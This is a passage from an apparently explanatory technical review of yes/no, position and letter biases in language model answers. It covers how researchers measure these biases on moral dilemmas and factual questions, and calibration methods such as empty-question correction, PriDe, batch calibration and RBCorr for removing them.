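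### Why GPT-5.6-Luna passed the flip test

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary test for yes/no bias. Its b was −0.08 when Yes was listed first, and the 95% interval included zero. Averaged over both orders, it answered Yes to 41% of the "approve" questions and 56% of the "oppose" questions. These shares add up to 97%, close to the 100% that a consistent model would give.

With letters, it affirmed 57% of the "approve" questions and 85% of the "oppose" questions. These shares total 142%, so it often affirmed both sides of the same dilemma. Its verdict attachment was +0.42. The attachment was positive for all five pairs of labels that Huang tested this way and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42.

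The yes/no test could have missed this because w is the sum of the word pull and the verdict attachment, which can cancel. If Luna has a verdict attachment of +0.42 toward affirming and a word pull of −0.45 toward "No", w is −0.03. Reversing the printed order doesn't separate the two, because both stay with the answer when its position changes.

Rather than cancellation, the explanation may be that Luna affirms more often when it has to look up what a label means. A strong pull toward "No" would probably extend to similar labels, but Luna's pull between the Chinese words was almost zero (+0.02), and it favored "I do" over "I do not" by +0.29. These tests don't settle the matter because their labels were not English "Yes" and "No".

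The finding also depends on the pair of verbs. Huang repeated all the forms with rewritten questions, in which Yes supported one course of action in the first version and the alternative in the second. Luna's verdict attachment fell to +0.13 with letters, +0.07 with the digits 1 and 2, and +0.13 with plus and minus signs, and all three intervals included zero. With the words Yes and No, Luna's b went from −0.08 to −0.35. A tester using the rewritten questions would have found that Luna leaned clearly towards No and showed little sign of verdict attachment.

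The value of +0.42 therefore reflects how Luna answers questions about approving and opposing, not a general tendency to agree. The same may be true of Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, but nobody has reported their results on the rewritten questions. GPT-5.4 mini leaned towards affirming with letters, digits and signs (+0.22 to +0.31). Sonnet 5 did so with letters and digits but leaned slightly the other way with signs.

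Huang and colleagues found a related effect with letters that stand for full statements, such as "I support what Elsa did". Models preferred the statement that repeated the question's word in all 48 combinations of model and language, by an average of +0.08. Huang and colleagues describe this as an echo of the word, but it could also be a mild tendency to affirm, since the statement that repeats the word is also the affirmative one. They measured a separate preference for the second statement in the list, which averaged +0.05, so reversing the list would not have removed the preference for the repeated word.

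### Ratings as a reference

The same b can mean different things on different dilemmas. On dilemmas where a model strongly favors one verdict, it gives that verdict in every format, so a test made up of such dilemmas will show almost no bias. To measure how strong each preference was, Huang also collected ratings, which don't involve Yes, No or letters.

Each model rated how acceptable it was to take an action and how acceptable it was to take the alternative. If a model rated the action 8 out of 10 and the alternative 3 out of 10, the difference was 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5. The average difference over all rating forms, θ, runs from −1 (firmly against the action) to +1 (firmly in favour). The forms varied in scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), in wording (three versions) and in whether the favourable end of the scale was at the top or the bottom. Each dilemma therefore had 24 forms, 12 for the action and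 12 for the alternative.

Ratings of the same dilemma agreed fairly well across these forms. The typical spread of θ between equivalent forms was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration, while ratings of different dilemmas spanned 1.35 to 1.98 points of the 2-point scale. In the median configuration, sampling noise accounted for about 10% of the variation between forms, so asking again in the same words would have improved the ratings much less than asking in different words.

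Even Sonnet 4.5, whose recorded answer was almost always No, ranked the dilemmas similarly in both kinds of test. The correlation between θ and the stance z from its yes/no answers was 0.81. Its opinions were still visible in the small differences between its answers to "approve" and "oppose".

Before using ratings as a reference, a tester needs to check that they differ between questions and also have a low spread between forms. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small open model that Huang tested separately, had a moderate spread of 0.20, but mostly because it rated nearly every dilemma close to the midpoint.

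### Susceptibility and decisiveness

Huang combines the ratings and the forced choices in one formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The susceptibility, m, measures the pull in units of the rating scale and is negative when the pull is towards No. The decisiveness, s, describes how quickly the verdict changes with the rating. Its name is slightly confusing, because a small s means a decisive model.

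This is the earlier sum of evidence and offset, written differently. The log-odds of Yes to the "approve" question are θ/s + m/s, where θ/s is the evidence and m/s is the offset. For the "oppose" question, the evidence changes sign and the offset stays the same. Fitting the position pull in the same way requires taking p+ and p− from a pair of forms that differ in the printed order.

Suppose m = −0.2 and s = 0.2. On a balanced dilemma, where θ = 0, p+ is σ(−1) = 0.27 and p− is σ(+1) = 0.73, so b = −0.46. On a dilemma where θ = +0.8, p+ is σ(3) = 0.95 and p− is σ(5) = 0.99, so b = −0.04. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a test made up of dilemmas like the second would make it look nearly unbiased.

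The average w was similarly small for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning (+0.01) and Gemini 3 Flash (−0.06). For GPT-5.4 mini, 17 of the 18 dilemmas were near a tie, so a strong pull would have been visible. Its fitted m was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. This is good evidence against a large bias, although Sonnet 4.6's m of −0.11 also falls within that interval.

For Gemini 3 Flash, only three dilemmas were near a tie, and 83% of its answer rates were at or close to 0% or 100%. Its fitted m/s was −1.19, which would imply a b of about −0.53 on a perfectly balanced dilemma. That is comparable to Haiku 4.5, whose average w was −0.40. But the interval for Gemini's m/s runs from −1.49 to almost zero, so harder questions are needed to determine whether the model is robust.

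The main attraction of the fit is that it might predict a model's bias on new questions. Huang tested this with ten new dilemmas and Haiku 4.5, and fixed the predictions before reading any of the model's yes/no answers to them. The simplest alternative is to assume that the old average will carry over:

| Component | Old average | Prediction from the fit | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | −0.40 | −0.44 | −0.49 |
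| Position | −0.33 | −0.37 | −0.32 |

The fit came closer for w, and the old average came closer for position. Predicted and observed values for individual dilemmas correlated poorly, at 0.20 and 0.39. The formula is therefore useful for detecting a test that was too easy, but this experiment gives little reason to trust its forecasts.

### What reasoning changed

Reasoning before the answer usually reduced the pulls in the Claude models, but not equally. The table compares each model without reasoning to the same model at the highest reasoning setting tested:

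| Model | w | Position | Verdict (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.40 → −0.27 | −0.33 → −0.14 | +0.04 → −0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.15 → −0.11 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.22 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.03 → −0.04 | −0.02 → 0.00 | +0.10 → +0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 |
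| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 | +0.42 → +0.23 |

For Sonnet 4.6, the preference for the last option almost disappeared, while w hardly changed. The value of −0.11 uses the more lenient of the two extraction rules. Both pulls mostly disappeared for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5.

GPT-5.4 mini went in the other direction. It had no measurable lean without reasoning, but its w rose to +0.18, a lean towards Yes, at the low reasoning setting. It then fell to +0.10 at the high setting. Its verdict attachment also peaked at the low setting, at +0.32. A tester therefore can't assume that turning on reasoning will remove a bias, and has to repeat the measurement at the setting users will have.

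Part of the improvement comes from models becoming more decisive. With reasoning, Haiku's fitted m for w shrank by 59%, from −0.42 to −0.17, but s shrank by about as much, from 0.38 to 0.14. The ratio m/s went from −1.11 to −1.21, so Haiku would be pulled towards No as strongly as before on a perfectly balanced dilemma, but the pull could change its answer on a narrower range of dilemmas. Haiku's position pull on a balanced dilemma did weaken, with m/s going from −0.91 to −0.44.

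A model may do little or no reasoning even when a tester turns reasoning on. Sonnet 5 at the low setting used no reasoning tokens in 99% of calls, and Sonnet 4.6 with a budget of 8,000 tokens typically used seven. Comparing such a configuration with one that has reasoning turned off does not measure the effect of reasoning, so reports need to include the number of reasoning tokens the model used.

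### How far to trust the components

Each contrast uses at most 18 dilemmas, no matter how many replies Huang collected for each dilemma. The 95% intervals come from resampling the dilemmas, and they are too narrow because there are so few. In a simulation based on the study's data, the intervals contained the true value 90% of the time on average and only 63% in the worst case. This doesn't cast doubt on the large pulls in Haiku and Sonnet 4.5, but components around 0.05 deserve little weight. The study also reports 276 components without correcting for the number of comparisons. If no model had any bias, about 14 would differ significantly from zero by chance, but 139 did.

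The assumption that "approve" and "oppose" are opposites matters more, since a neutral respondent could answer No to both. The rewritten questions aren't perfect opposites either. A respondent can reject both courses of action, and with Yes printed first, Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 answered No to nearly all of these questions. Rewriting the questions changed the results for all three configurations that Huang tested this way. Haiku's w went from −0.40 to −0.58 and Sonnet 4.5's from −0.70 to −0.85, while Sonnet 4.5's position pull halved to −0.11. The direction of these pulls stayed the same in the two Claude models, but their size depended on the questions.

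Components can also change over time. Huang compared answers that Sonnet 4.6 gave without reasoning in June and August, under the same model name. A measure of the order effect shrank from −0.18 to −0.09, while a measure of the overall bias stayed at −0.27. The order comparison used only 11 matched groups, so the size of the change is uncertain. Anthropic states that the model's weights don't change under one name, but the software that serves the model can.

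These findings all concern contested moral dilemmas. On factual questions, models usually have stronger evidence for one answer, so these pulls have less effect on the choice, and their relative strengths could be different.

### A smaller version

Most testers don't need 1.35 million replies. The part of Huang's study that measured verdict attachment with letters took only 576 to 1,152 calls per configuration, because it used one wording and repeated each form four to eight times. Repeats add little, so a tester with a similar budget should ask more questions once each instead. The following 14 prompts per question cover all the components:

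| Prompts | Number | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no: two opposite questions, two printed orders | 4 | w, position |
| Letters: two opposite questions, two meanings, two printed orders | 8 | Verdict attachment, letter pull, position |
| Ratings of the action and its alternative | 2 | Stance |

With 100 questions, this takes 1,400 calls. Luna's verdict attachment had an interval of about ±0.15 with 18 dilemmas. If other questions vary about as much, 100 of them should narrow the interval to less than ±0.10, even with the extra noise from asking only once. That is enough to detect the larger pulls in these tables, but not to distinguish a pull of 0.05 from zero.

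For half of the questions, the two opposite versions should differ in their verb, as with "approve" and "oppose". For the other half, Yes should support one course of action in the first version and the alternative in the second. If a component appears in only one half, it probably comes from the wording. Subtracting the verdict attachment from w then gives an estimate of the word pull, assuming the model affirms as readily with letters as with words. Luna gives a reason to doubt that assumption.

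The tester should use the ratings to check that a good share of the questions are close to a tie, and replace some if not. For factual questions, the tester can use the known answers instead of ratings, and accuracy shows whether the questions were hard enough. Sending the prompts directly to the model's programming interface is also worthwhile, because command-line tools for programmers can add thousands of words of instructions. For Haiku, the measured bias differed by 0.23 between the two routes, although part of that difference may come from testing on different dates.

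Running only the four yes/no prompts takes 400 calls instead of 1,400. These prompts show any preference for the last option, but they give only the sum of the word pull and the verdict attachment. A sum near zero could therefore mean that the two act in opposite directions and cancel out.

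## Telling a biased answer from a missing one

Suppose a model answers No when asked whether a film's director is from Austria, and the correct answer is Yes. The model may believe that the director is from another country, it may favour the word "No", or it may not know. The answer is the same in each case, but further prompts can tell the causes apart:

| Why the model says No | Choosing between a statement and its opposite | When offered "I don't know" | Asked whether the director is from outside Austria |
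|---|---|---|---|
| It believes No | Picks the negative statement in any order | Keeps No | Yes |
| It favours the word | Follows its evidence | Mostly keeps No | Often No |
| It does not know | Changes with the order | Switches | A guess |

In practice, bias and missing information combine. When a model has learned nothing about a question, its evidence for one option over another is close to zero, so even a small bias determines the answer.

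### Rejecting true statements

Song, Yu and Yoon (2024), in *Large Language Models are Skeptics*, gave three models 2,290 yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, each with a passage of relevant facts. One prompt stated the correct answer and another stated the wrong one, and the model had to judge each statement True or False. With undecided replies excluded, Mistral 7B rejected 57% of the true statements and accepted 27% of the false ones. The figures were 47% and 22% for ChatGPT, and 26% and 18% for GPT-4. One question was whether quartz could be useful to humans if plants died off and there was no oxygen. ChatGPT replied False both when told that the answer was No and when told that it was Yes.

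These results fit any of the three causes. The models may have favored the word "False", favored rejecting statements, or failed to find the answer in the passage. One result suggests that missing information matters. When GPT-4 first rewrote the passage and the question in its own words, it rejected 45% of the true statements, compared with 26% without the rewriting, and accepted only 10% of the false ones. Its rewrites were often empty, such as a remark that there was no information related to the question. GPT-4 apparently treated the lack of information as a reason to answer False.

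### Sorting questions by what the model knows

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, the same three researchers measured the models' knowledge separately from their yes/no answers. They used seven datasets to test Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced.

For the three datasets of yes/no questions, the researchers used GPT-4o to turn each question into a statement and its opposite. "Would the top of Mount Fuji stick out of the Sea of Japan?" became one statement that the top would stick out and another that it would sink. The tested model reasoned step by step and then chose the first statement, the second or "I don't know", so it never had to write "Yes" or "No". The researchers shuffled the three options three times and kept only the questions on which the model made the same choice each time.

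The other four datasets ask for short answers, such as a name or a country. Here the model wrote its own answer or "Unanswerable", and GPT-4o checked whether the answer matched the correct one. The researchers then sorted each model's questions into three groups:

- **Known:** the model gave the correct answer.
- **Wrongly known:** it gave an incorrect answer.
- **Unknown:** it said that it did not know.

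Each model has its own groups, so a question that is known for GPT-4o may be unknown for Llama. The models reasoned during the sorting but not in the basic yes/no test, so a model may be able to work out a "known" answer but not give it immediately. Some groups are also small, such as Llama's unknown group for one dataset, which has only 14 yes-questions and 18 no-questions.

### The negative bias score

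The researchers then asked every question in two formats, once as a yes/no question and once as a choice between two options with the same meanings as Yes and No. In each format they calculated the accuracy gap, which is positive when a model leans towards No. The negative bias score is half the difference between the gaps:

score = ½ × (gap in yes/no format − gap in statement format)

Here is an example with invented numbers:

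| Format | Correct on yes-questions | Correct on no-questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 50% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Two statements | 65% | 75% | 0.10 |

The score is ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.15. On a balanced question set, this is the extra share of negative answers that the yes/no format produces. The invented model says No to 70% of the yes/no questions and picks the negative statement 55% of the time, a difference of 15 percentage points.

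Subtracting the second gap is meant to remove the effect of honest disbelief. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the director is German. The yes-question asks about Austria, the correct answer, and the no-question asks about a made-up wrong answer, such as the United States. The researchers chose a made-up answer that differed from the model's own, so a consistent model would say No to both questions. Its yes/no gap would be 1.0 even if it had no bias towards the word "No". The same belief would lead it to pick the negative statement both times, so the second gap would also be 1.0 and the score would be zero.

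The score is only as reliable as the statement format, which can have its own biases. On the HotpotQA dataset, Llama's gap with statements was −0.46 for known questions, −0.47 for wrongly known ones and −0.44 for unknown ones. It strongly favoured the affirmative statement in all three groups, as would happen if it preferred the letter A and A always meant yes. Its yes/no gap on the known questions was only 0.01, yet its score was 0.23. Testers should therefore report both gaps along with the score, and balance the letters and the order of the statements.

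### The bias is largest where knowledge is missing

Averaged over the four models and seven datasets, the scores were:

| Condition | Known | Wrongly known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| With relevant context | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| With an "I don't know" option | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The score for unknown questions was positive in 24 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Llama's average was the highest (0.40), followed by Qwen's (0.28) and GPT-4o's (0.21), while Mistral's was slightly negative (−0.04). The researchers conclude that models answer No as a shortcut when they lack the knowledge to answer.

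A constant offset could produce a similar pattern without any such shortcut. For example, a hypothetical model with a constant criterion of +0.5 and a sensitivity of 3 on known questions would get 84% of yes-questions and 98% of no-questions right, a gap of 14 percentage points. If its sensitivity fell to 0.5 on unknown questions, it would get 40% and 77% right, and the gap would grow to 37 points.

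The published gaps and F1 scores (a measure that combines accuracy on both answers) are enough to estimate the actual criteria on HotpotQA, where the groups have almost equal numbers of yes-questions and no-questions:

| Model | Criterion, known questions | Criterion, unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −0.1 | 0.3 |

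All four models required more evidence for Yes when they did not know the answer. The same calculation for another dataset, MuSiQue, gives shifts in the same direction. A constant offset might explain Qwen's shift, because the criterion is measured relative to the spread of the evidence, which may be smaller for unknown questions. It can't explain the shifts in the other three models, because their criteria were close to zero or favoured Yes on known questions, and a smaller spread would not turn that into a lean towards No.

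The conclusion that ignorance itself pushes these models towards No therefore seems right, but the cause may not be a preference for the word. When a model has no information about who directed a film, both the correct country and the made-up one may seem unfamiliar. If unfamiliarity counts as evidence against a claim, No becomes more likely for both.

### Adding context or an "I don't know" option

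If missing knowledge causes the bias, supplying the knowledge should reduce it. Adding the relevant facts to the prompt lowered the average score for unknown questions from 0.21 to 0.07 and the gap in the yes/no format from 0.45 to 0.20. Some bias remained, particularly in Qwen, whose yes/no gap was still 0.41. Either the models didn't always use the facts, or part of their bias has another source.

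The "I don't know" option lowered the score even further, but that result is partly circular because the unknown group consists of questions the model had already answered with "I don't know" when allowed to. The changes in individual answers are more informative. In the yes/no format, GPT-4o switched to "I don't know" on 62% of its wrong Nos on unknown questions and 34% of its correct Yeses, so it had evidently given many of its Nos for lack of an "I don't know" option.

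Models can also overuse the option. On questions it could answer, Qwen withdrew 60% of its correct Nos but 9% of its correct Yeses. As a result, its yes/no gap went from +0.34 to −0.25, so its remaining answers leaned towards Yes. GPT-4o withdrew 7% of its correct Nos and 3% of its correct Yeses. A tester who adds the option should therefore check how many correct Yeses and Nos it removes.

Changing only the answer format also helped. With "(A) Yes" and "(B) No" printed after the question, the gap was usually smaller than in the plain yes/no format for every model except Mistral. Writing "No" directly therefore seems to contribute to the bias, which the study also links to attention heads that favour "No".

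### Why reasoning increased the score

Step-by-step reasoning raised the average score for unknown questions from 0.21 to 0.28. Huang later found that reasoning usually shrinks the pulls of word and position in Claude models. Part of this disagreement comes from the measure, as the separate gaps for unknown questions show:

| Model | Yes/no gap | Statement gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 → 0.54 | −0.15 → −0.22 | 0.40 → 0.38 |
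| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.83 → 0.79 | 0.26 → −0.03 | 0.28 → 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 → 0.33 | 0.13 → 0.17 | −0.04 → 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | 0.27 → 0.42 | −0.16 → −0.05 | 0.21 → 0.24 |

Qwen's score rose the most, although its lean towards No in yes/no answers fell slightly. The score rose because reasoning removed Qwen's preference for negative statements. By Huang's measure, which doesn't subtract a second format, Qwen would have improved slightly. In Mistral and GPT-4o, however, reasoning did make No more common in yes/no answers, and the choice of measure can't explain that.

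The tasks also differ, in that a moral dilemma contains most of what a model needs to reach a decision, while reasoning about an unknown fact may only expose a lack of evidence. For example, GPT-4o correctly answered Yes without reasoning when asked whether the author of *Elizabeth and After* attended the University of Toronto. With reasoning, it identified the author as Matt Cohen, wrote that no widely available information indicated he had studied there, and answered No. When the prompt included the relevant facts, reasoning raised the average score for unknown questions only from 0.07 to 0.09, which fits this explanation.

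The models also differ. *A Multifaceted Analysis* prompted models that had no built-in reasoning mode with "Let's think step by step", whereas Huang tested newer models at their own reasoning settings. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to test current models on the unknown questions in both formats, with reasoning on and off.

### Looking for ignorance inside the model

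Another approach is to look for signs of missing knowledge in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers. Most probes for truth have only two outputs, true and false, so they have no category for a statement the model has no information about.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third category to true and false, for statements that no model could know, and tested 16 open models with about 3 to 15 billion parameters. They generated these statements from invented places, medicines and words, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," and searched databases and the web to check that the names didn't exist. Two-category probes often classified these statements as true or false with high confidence, even when allowed to abstain. A three-category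 probe was much better at separating them from true and false statements. The internal directions for true and false were also not exact opposites, so a weak signal for "true" doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents a statement as false.

When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one label, such as "false" for Qwen2.5 14B. Its answers therefore blurred a distinction that a probe could find in its activations. However, invented names may be easier to detect than ordinary gaps in knowledge because they look unusual. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that statements with these names need further checks as a stand-in for things a model doesn't know.

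A probe that separates true from false statements may be detecting something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its output is true. A recall signal would still help identify answers a model gives without knowing, but it couldn't show that the model believes the statement it recalls.

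### Is No a reasonable default?

If someone who knows nothing about a director has to guess whether he is from Austria, No is a good guess. With ten equally likely countries, the claim has a 10% chance of being true, which corresponds to log-odds of −2.2. Most specific claims one could make about the director are false. On a balanced test, half of the correct answers are Yes, and always guessing No gets all of those questions wrong, but the model has no information about this balance.

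There are two objections to guessing No. People don't choose their questions at random, and someone who asks about Austria often has a reason to suspect that it's the right answer. The reader also can't tell a guess from knowledge. If a doctor asks whether a drug treats a condition, No suggests that the model has grounds for rejecting the claim. Guessing No is defensible when the format allows only two answers, but a plain No is misleading when the model could have answered "I don't know."

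If the models leaned towards "no" because they were sensibly guessing that specific claims are usually false, they should also have preferred negative statements. On unknown questions, the average gap was 0.45 in the yes/no format but only 0.02 with statements, so this guess doesn't seem to explain most of the lean. The averages are weaker evidence about individual models, because Llama and GPT-4o favoured affirmative statements and Qwen favoured negative ones.

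The results on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, suggest that some models adjust their guesses to the kind of question. A typical question asks whether a certain protein influences the survival of cancer patients, and researchers often ask such questions because they have found an effect. On the unknown questions in this set, GPT-4o and Mistral leaned towards the affirmative answer in both formats. GPT-4o's gaps were −0.23 for yes/no and −0.53 for statements. Qwen still leaned strongly towards No in the yes/no format (0.74) but hardly at all with statements (0.08), which looks more like a response to the format than to the kind of question.

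A more direct test would take questions that a model doesn't know and vary how likely the claim is. A sensible guess and a pull towards the word then lead to different answers:

| Question about an unknown director | Sensible guess | Strong pull towards "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Is he from Austria? | No | No |
| Is he from Europe? | Yes more often | No |
| Is he from outside Austria? | Yes | No |
| Is he from Austria, if 80% of such claims in this test are true? | Yes | No |

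The last row uses the same kind of information that Laubrock gave models about the share of AI-written texts. In Laubrock's tests, just adding a sentence about the share moved the criterion by 0.42 on average, so the tester should compare a stated 20% with a stated 80%, not with a prompt that gives no figure. The tester should also allow for the wording, because the finished Gemma 3 4B shifted its log-odds by 10.65 when the sentence gave the share of AI texts first, but by 5.61 when it gave the share of human texts first. Both shifts are well above the ideal 2.77.

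## Correcting the answer probabilities

If a model has a constant offset of −1.5, adding 1.5 to the log-odds for every question removes it. The offset is hard to estimate because the log-odds for any real question also reflect evidence about the answer. Correction methods differ mainly in how they separate the offset from the evidence. Many papers call this correction calibration, a word that more often means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right.

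### Subtracting the answer to an empty question

This line of work began with Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*. They studied GPT-3 with few-shot prompts, which show the model a few worked examples before the question. Merely reordering four examples in a prompt about film reviews could move the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%. They attributed this instability to three biases:

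- **Majority-label bias** is a pull towards the most common answer among the examples. On a fact-recall test with four examples, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the examples' answers, although only 24.7% should have.
- **Recency bias** is a pull towards answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
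- **Common-token bias** is a pull towards words that are frequent in the pretraining text. When GPT-3 sorted articles into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Together, these biases mostly shift the probabilities in one direction. With one prompt, the model called too many reviews positive at the usual cutoff of 0.50, but a cutoff of 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. To estimate the shift without labelled data, Zhao and colleagues kept the prompt and replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give "Positive" a probability of 50%, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. The correction divides by these probabilities and picks the answer with the highest result:

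score(answer) = P(answer | question) / P(answer | empty question)

This correction subtracts ln(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, from the log-odds of "Positive". A review with a 58% probability of "Positive" has log-odds of 0.32, which fall to −0.16, so the recorded answer changes to "Negative".

With eight examples in the prompt, the correction raised the smaller model's average accuracy on film reviews from 54.0% to 82.0%. The largest GPT-3 already scored 95.6% and did not improve. The size of the gain also depended on the empty text. In one comparison, accuracy was 66.5% without a correction, 69.1% with "the" as the empty text and 79.4% with "the man." Zhao and colleagues therefore averaged over three empty texts.

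The method can fail when the empty question itself favours one answer. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If both the sentence and the question are "N/A", they match, which makes the model more likely to say that the answer is there. The correction then subtracts a bias that real questions don't produce. Correcting with "N/A" lowered the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%, and correcting with random words lowered it to 65.6%. The larger PaLM 2-L gained five points from "N/A" on the same test, so the effect is hard to predict.

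In their 2025 study of yes/no questions, Bhatt and Ivanova measured the probabilities of Yes and No with no text before them. For questions with a line of context and a prompt that included examples, subtracting these values changed the average bias by −208%, which left the models with a slightly larger bias in the opposite direction.

### Options that compete with other wordings

Dividing by a baseline probability also addresses a problem with options that are phrases instead of letters. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The best option is "whirlpool bath", but a model would more naturally write "bathtub", which isn't listed. "Bathtub" takes probability away from "whirlpool bath", so a worse option with more common wording can score higher.

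Their score measures how much the question raises an option's probability above its level after a short generic prompt, such as "the answer is:":

score(option) = log P(option | question) − log P(option | generic prompt)

Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.0001 after the generic prompt, while "whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.0002 and 0.000001, respectively. After the question, "puddle" is five times as probable as "whirlpool bath". But compared with the generic prompt, the question makes "puddle" 10 times as probable and "whirlpool bath" 200 times as probable, so the score favours "whirlpool bath".

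With this score, the largest GPT-3's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on one set of science questions but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on another. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the change ranged from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 1.5 across four sizes of GPT-3. The BoolQ result is unsurprising, because the generic prompt gives the same two baseline probabilities for every yes/no question, so the method subtracts a constant estimated from an almost empty prompt. It therefore has the same weakness as "N/A".

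### Changing the order of the options

With lettered options, a tester can estimate the bias from real questions by asking them again in a different order. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models this way. Llama 30B scored 68.2% on MMLU when the correct answer was always A and 41.2% when it was always D. Averaging over orders evens this out:

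P(option) = average over orders of P(letter the option has in that order)

Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough for each option to appear once under each letter. The letters stay in order from A at the top of the list to D at the bottom, so the rotations also balance position.

Averaging log probabilities over both option orders, instead of probabilities, removes a constant pull exactly. Suppose the evidence for option X over option Y is +1.0 in log-odds and the model has a pull of +2.0 towards A. The log-odds for X are +3.0 when X is A and −1.0 when X is B. Their average is +1.0, which matches the evidence and corresponds to a probability of 0.73. Averaging the two probabilities, 0.95 and 0.27, gives 0.61, which still favors X but with less confidence.

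In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) multiplied the probabilities from two opposite orders of the answer options, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MMLU from 59.4% to 61.8%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding log probabilities over all rotations of the options for small models that chose the first letter about 95% of the time. The log probabilities can still carry information about the question when the bias is so strong that the chosen letter reveals almost nothing about it.

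Asking every question four times is expensive, so Zheng and colleagues developed PriDe, which reorders only a small share of the questions. It treats the observed probability of a letter as the product of two factors, a prior for the letter and a belief about the option's content. Over a full set of rotations, every option contributes equally to every letter, so any remaining difference between the letters comes from the prior:

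log prior(letter) = average over rotations of log P(letter) + constant

In the example with X and Y, A leads B by 3.0 in one order and by 1.0 in the other. The average, 2.0, is the bias towards A. If A leads by 1.5 on a new question, PriDe subtracts 2.0, which puts B ahead by 0.5, and records B.

PriDe averages the priors from the reordered questions and uses that average to correct the rest, without needing to know any correct answers. The estimates were stable whether Zheng and colleagues reordered 2% or 20% of the questions. A prior from one subject area also worked reasonably well in another, though accuracy fell slightly when the areas were very different.

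Results on newer models are less encouraging. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, had ten leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rate film reviews from 1 to 5. Reversing the scale, so that 1 meant "very positive", changed 8.5% to 19.5% of the verdicts. In follow-up tests on several datasets, neither PriDe nor the empty-question method reduced this kind of instability. If a model sometimes treats a reversed scale as the usual one, the digit it wrongly favours depends on the review, so subtracting a constant wouldn't help.

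When the answers are the words Yes and No, reordering balances only their position and leaves the pull of the word in place.

### Subtracting the average over real questions

Zhou and colleagues took the baseline from the test questions themselves. Their method, batch calibration, averages each answer's log probability over a batch of unlabelled questions and subtracts the result:

score(answer) = log P(answer | question) − average log P(answer) over the batch

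Across 13 tasks, this method raised PaLM 2-S's average accuracy from 66.2% to 74.4%, while the empty-question method lowered it to 62.4%. About ten unlabelled questions were enough for a strong result. With labelled questions, the tester can also multiply the average by the factor that gives the best accuracy, which added another percentage point.

A batch average contains evidence as well as bias, and the evidence cancels only if the batch is balanced. Bhatt and Ivanova therefore based RBCorr on a balanced calibration set with known answers. They compute the mean log probability of each answer on that set and subtract it on all other questions. Suppose the means are −1.6 for Yes and −0.6 for No, and a new question has these values:

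| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | −1.1 | −0.8 |
| Calibration mean | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| Corrected score | +0.5 | −0.2 |

The estimated offset is −1.0 in log-odds. Subtracting it raises the question's log-odds from −0.3 to +0.7, which changes the recorded answer from No to Yes. The corrected scores are no longer log probabilities, which can't be positive, but rescaling them gives a P(Yes) of 0.67.

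Bhatt and Ivanova tested RBCorr on 12 models from the Falcon3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, using ten question sets. Bias, measured by total variation distance, usually fell, and accuracy rose or stayed about the same. For the two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, they also compared RBCorr with the empty-question and batch methods. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points for four of the sets:

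| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy before | Empty question | Batch mean | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (yes/no) | Base | 74.2% | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 78.8% | +3.2 | +5.2 | +5.8 |
| bAbI reading comprehension (yes/no) | Base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
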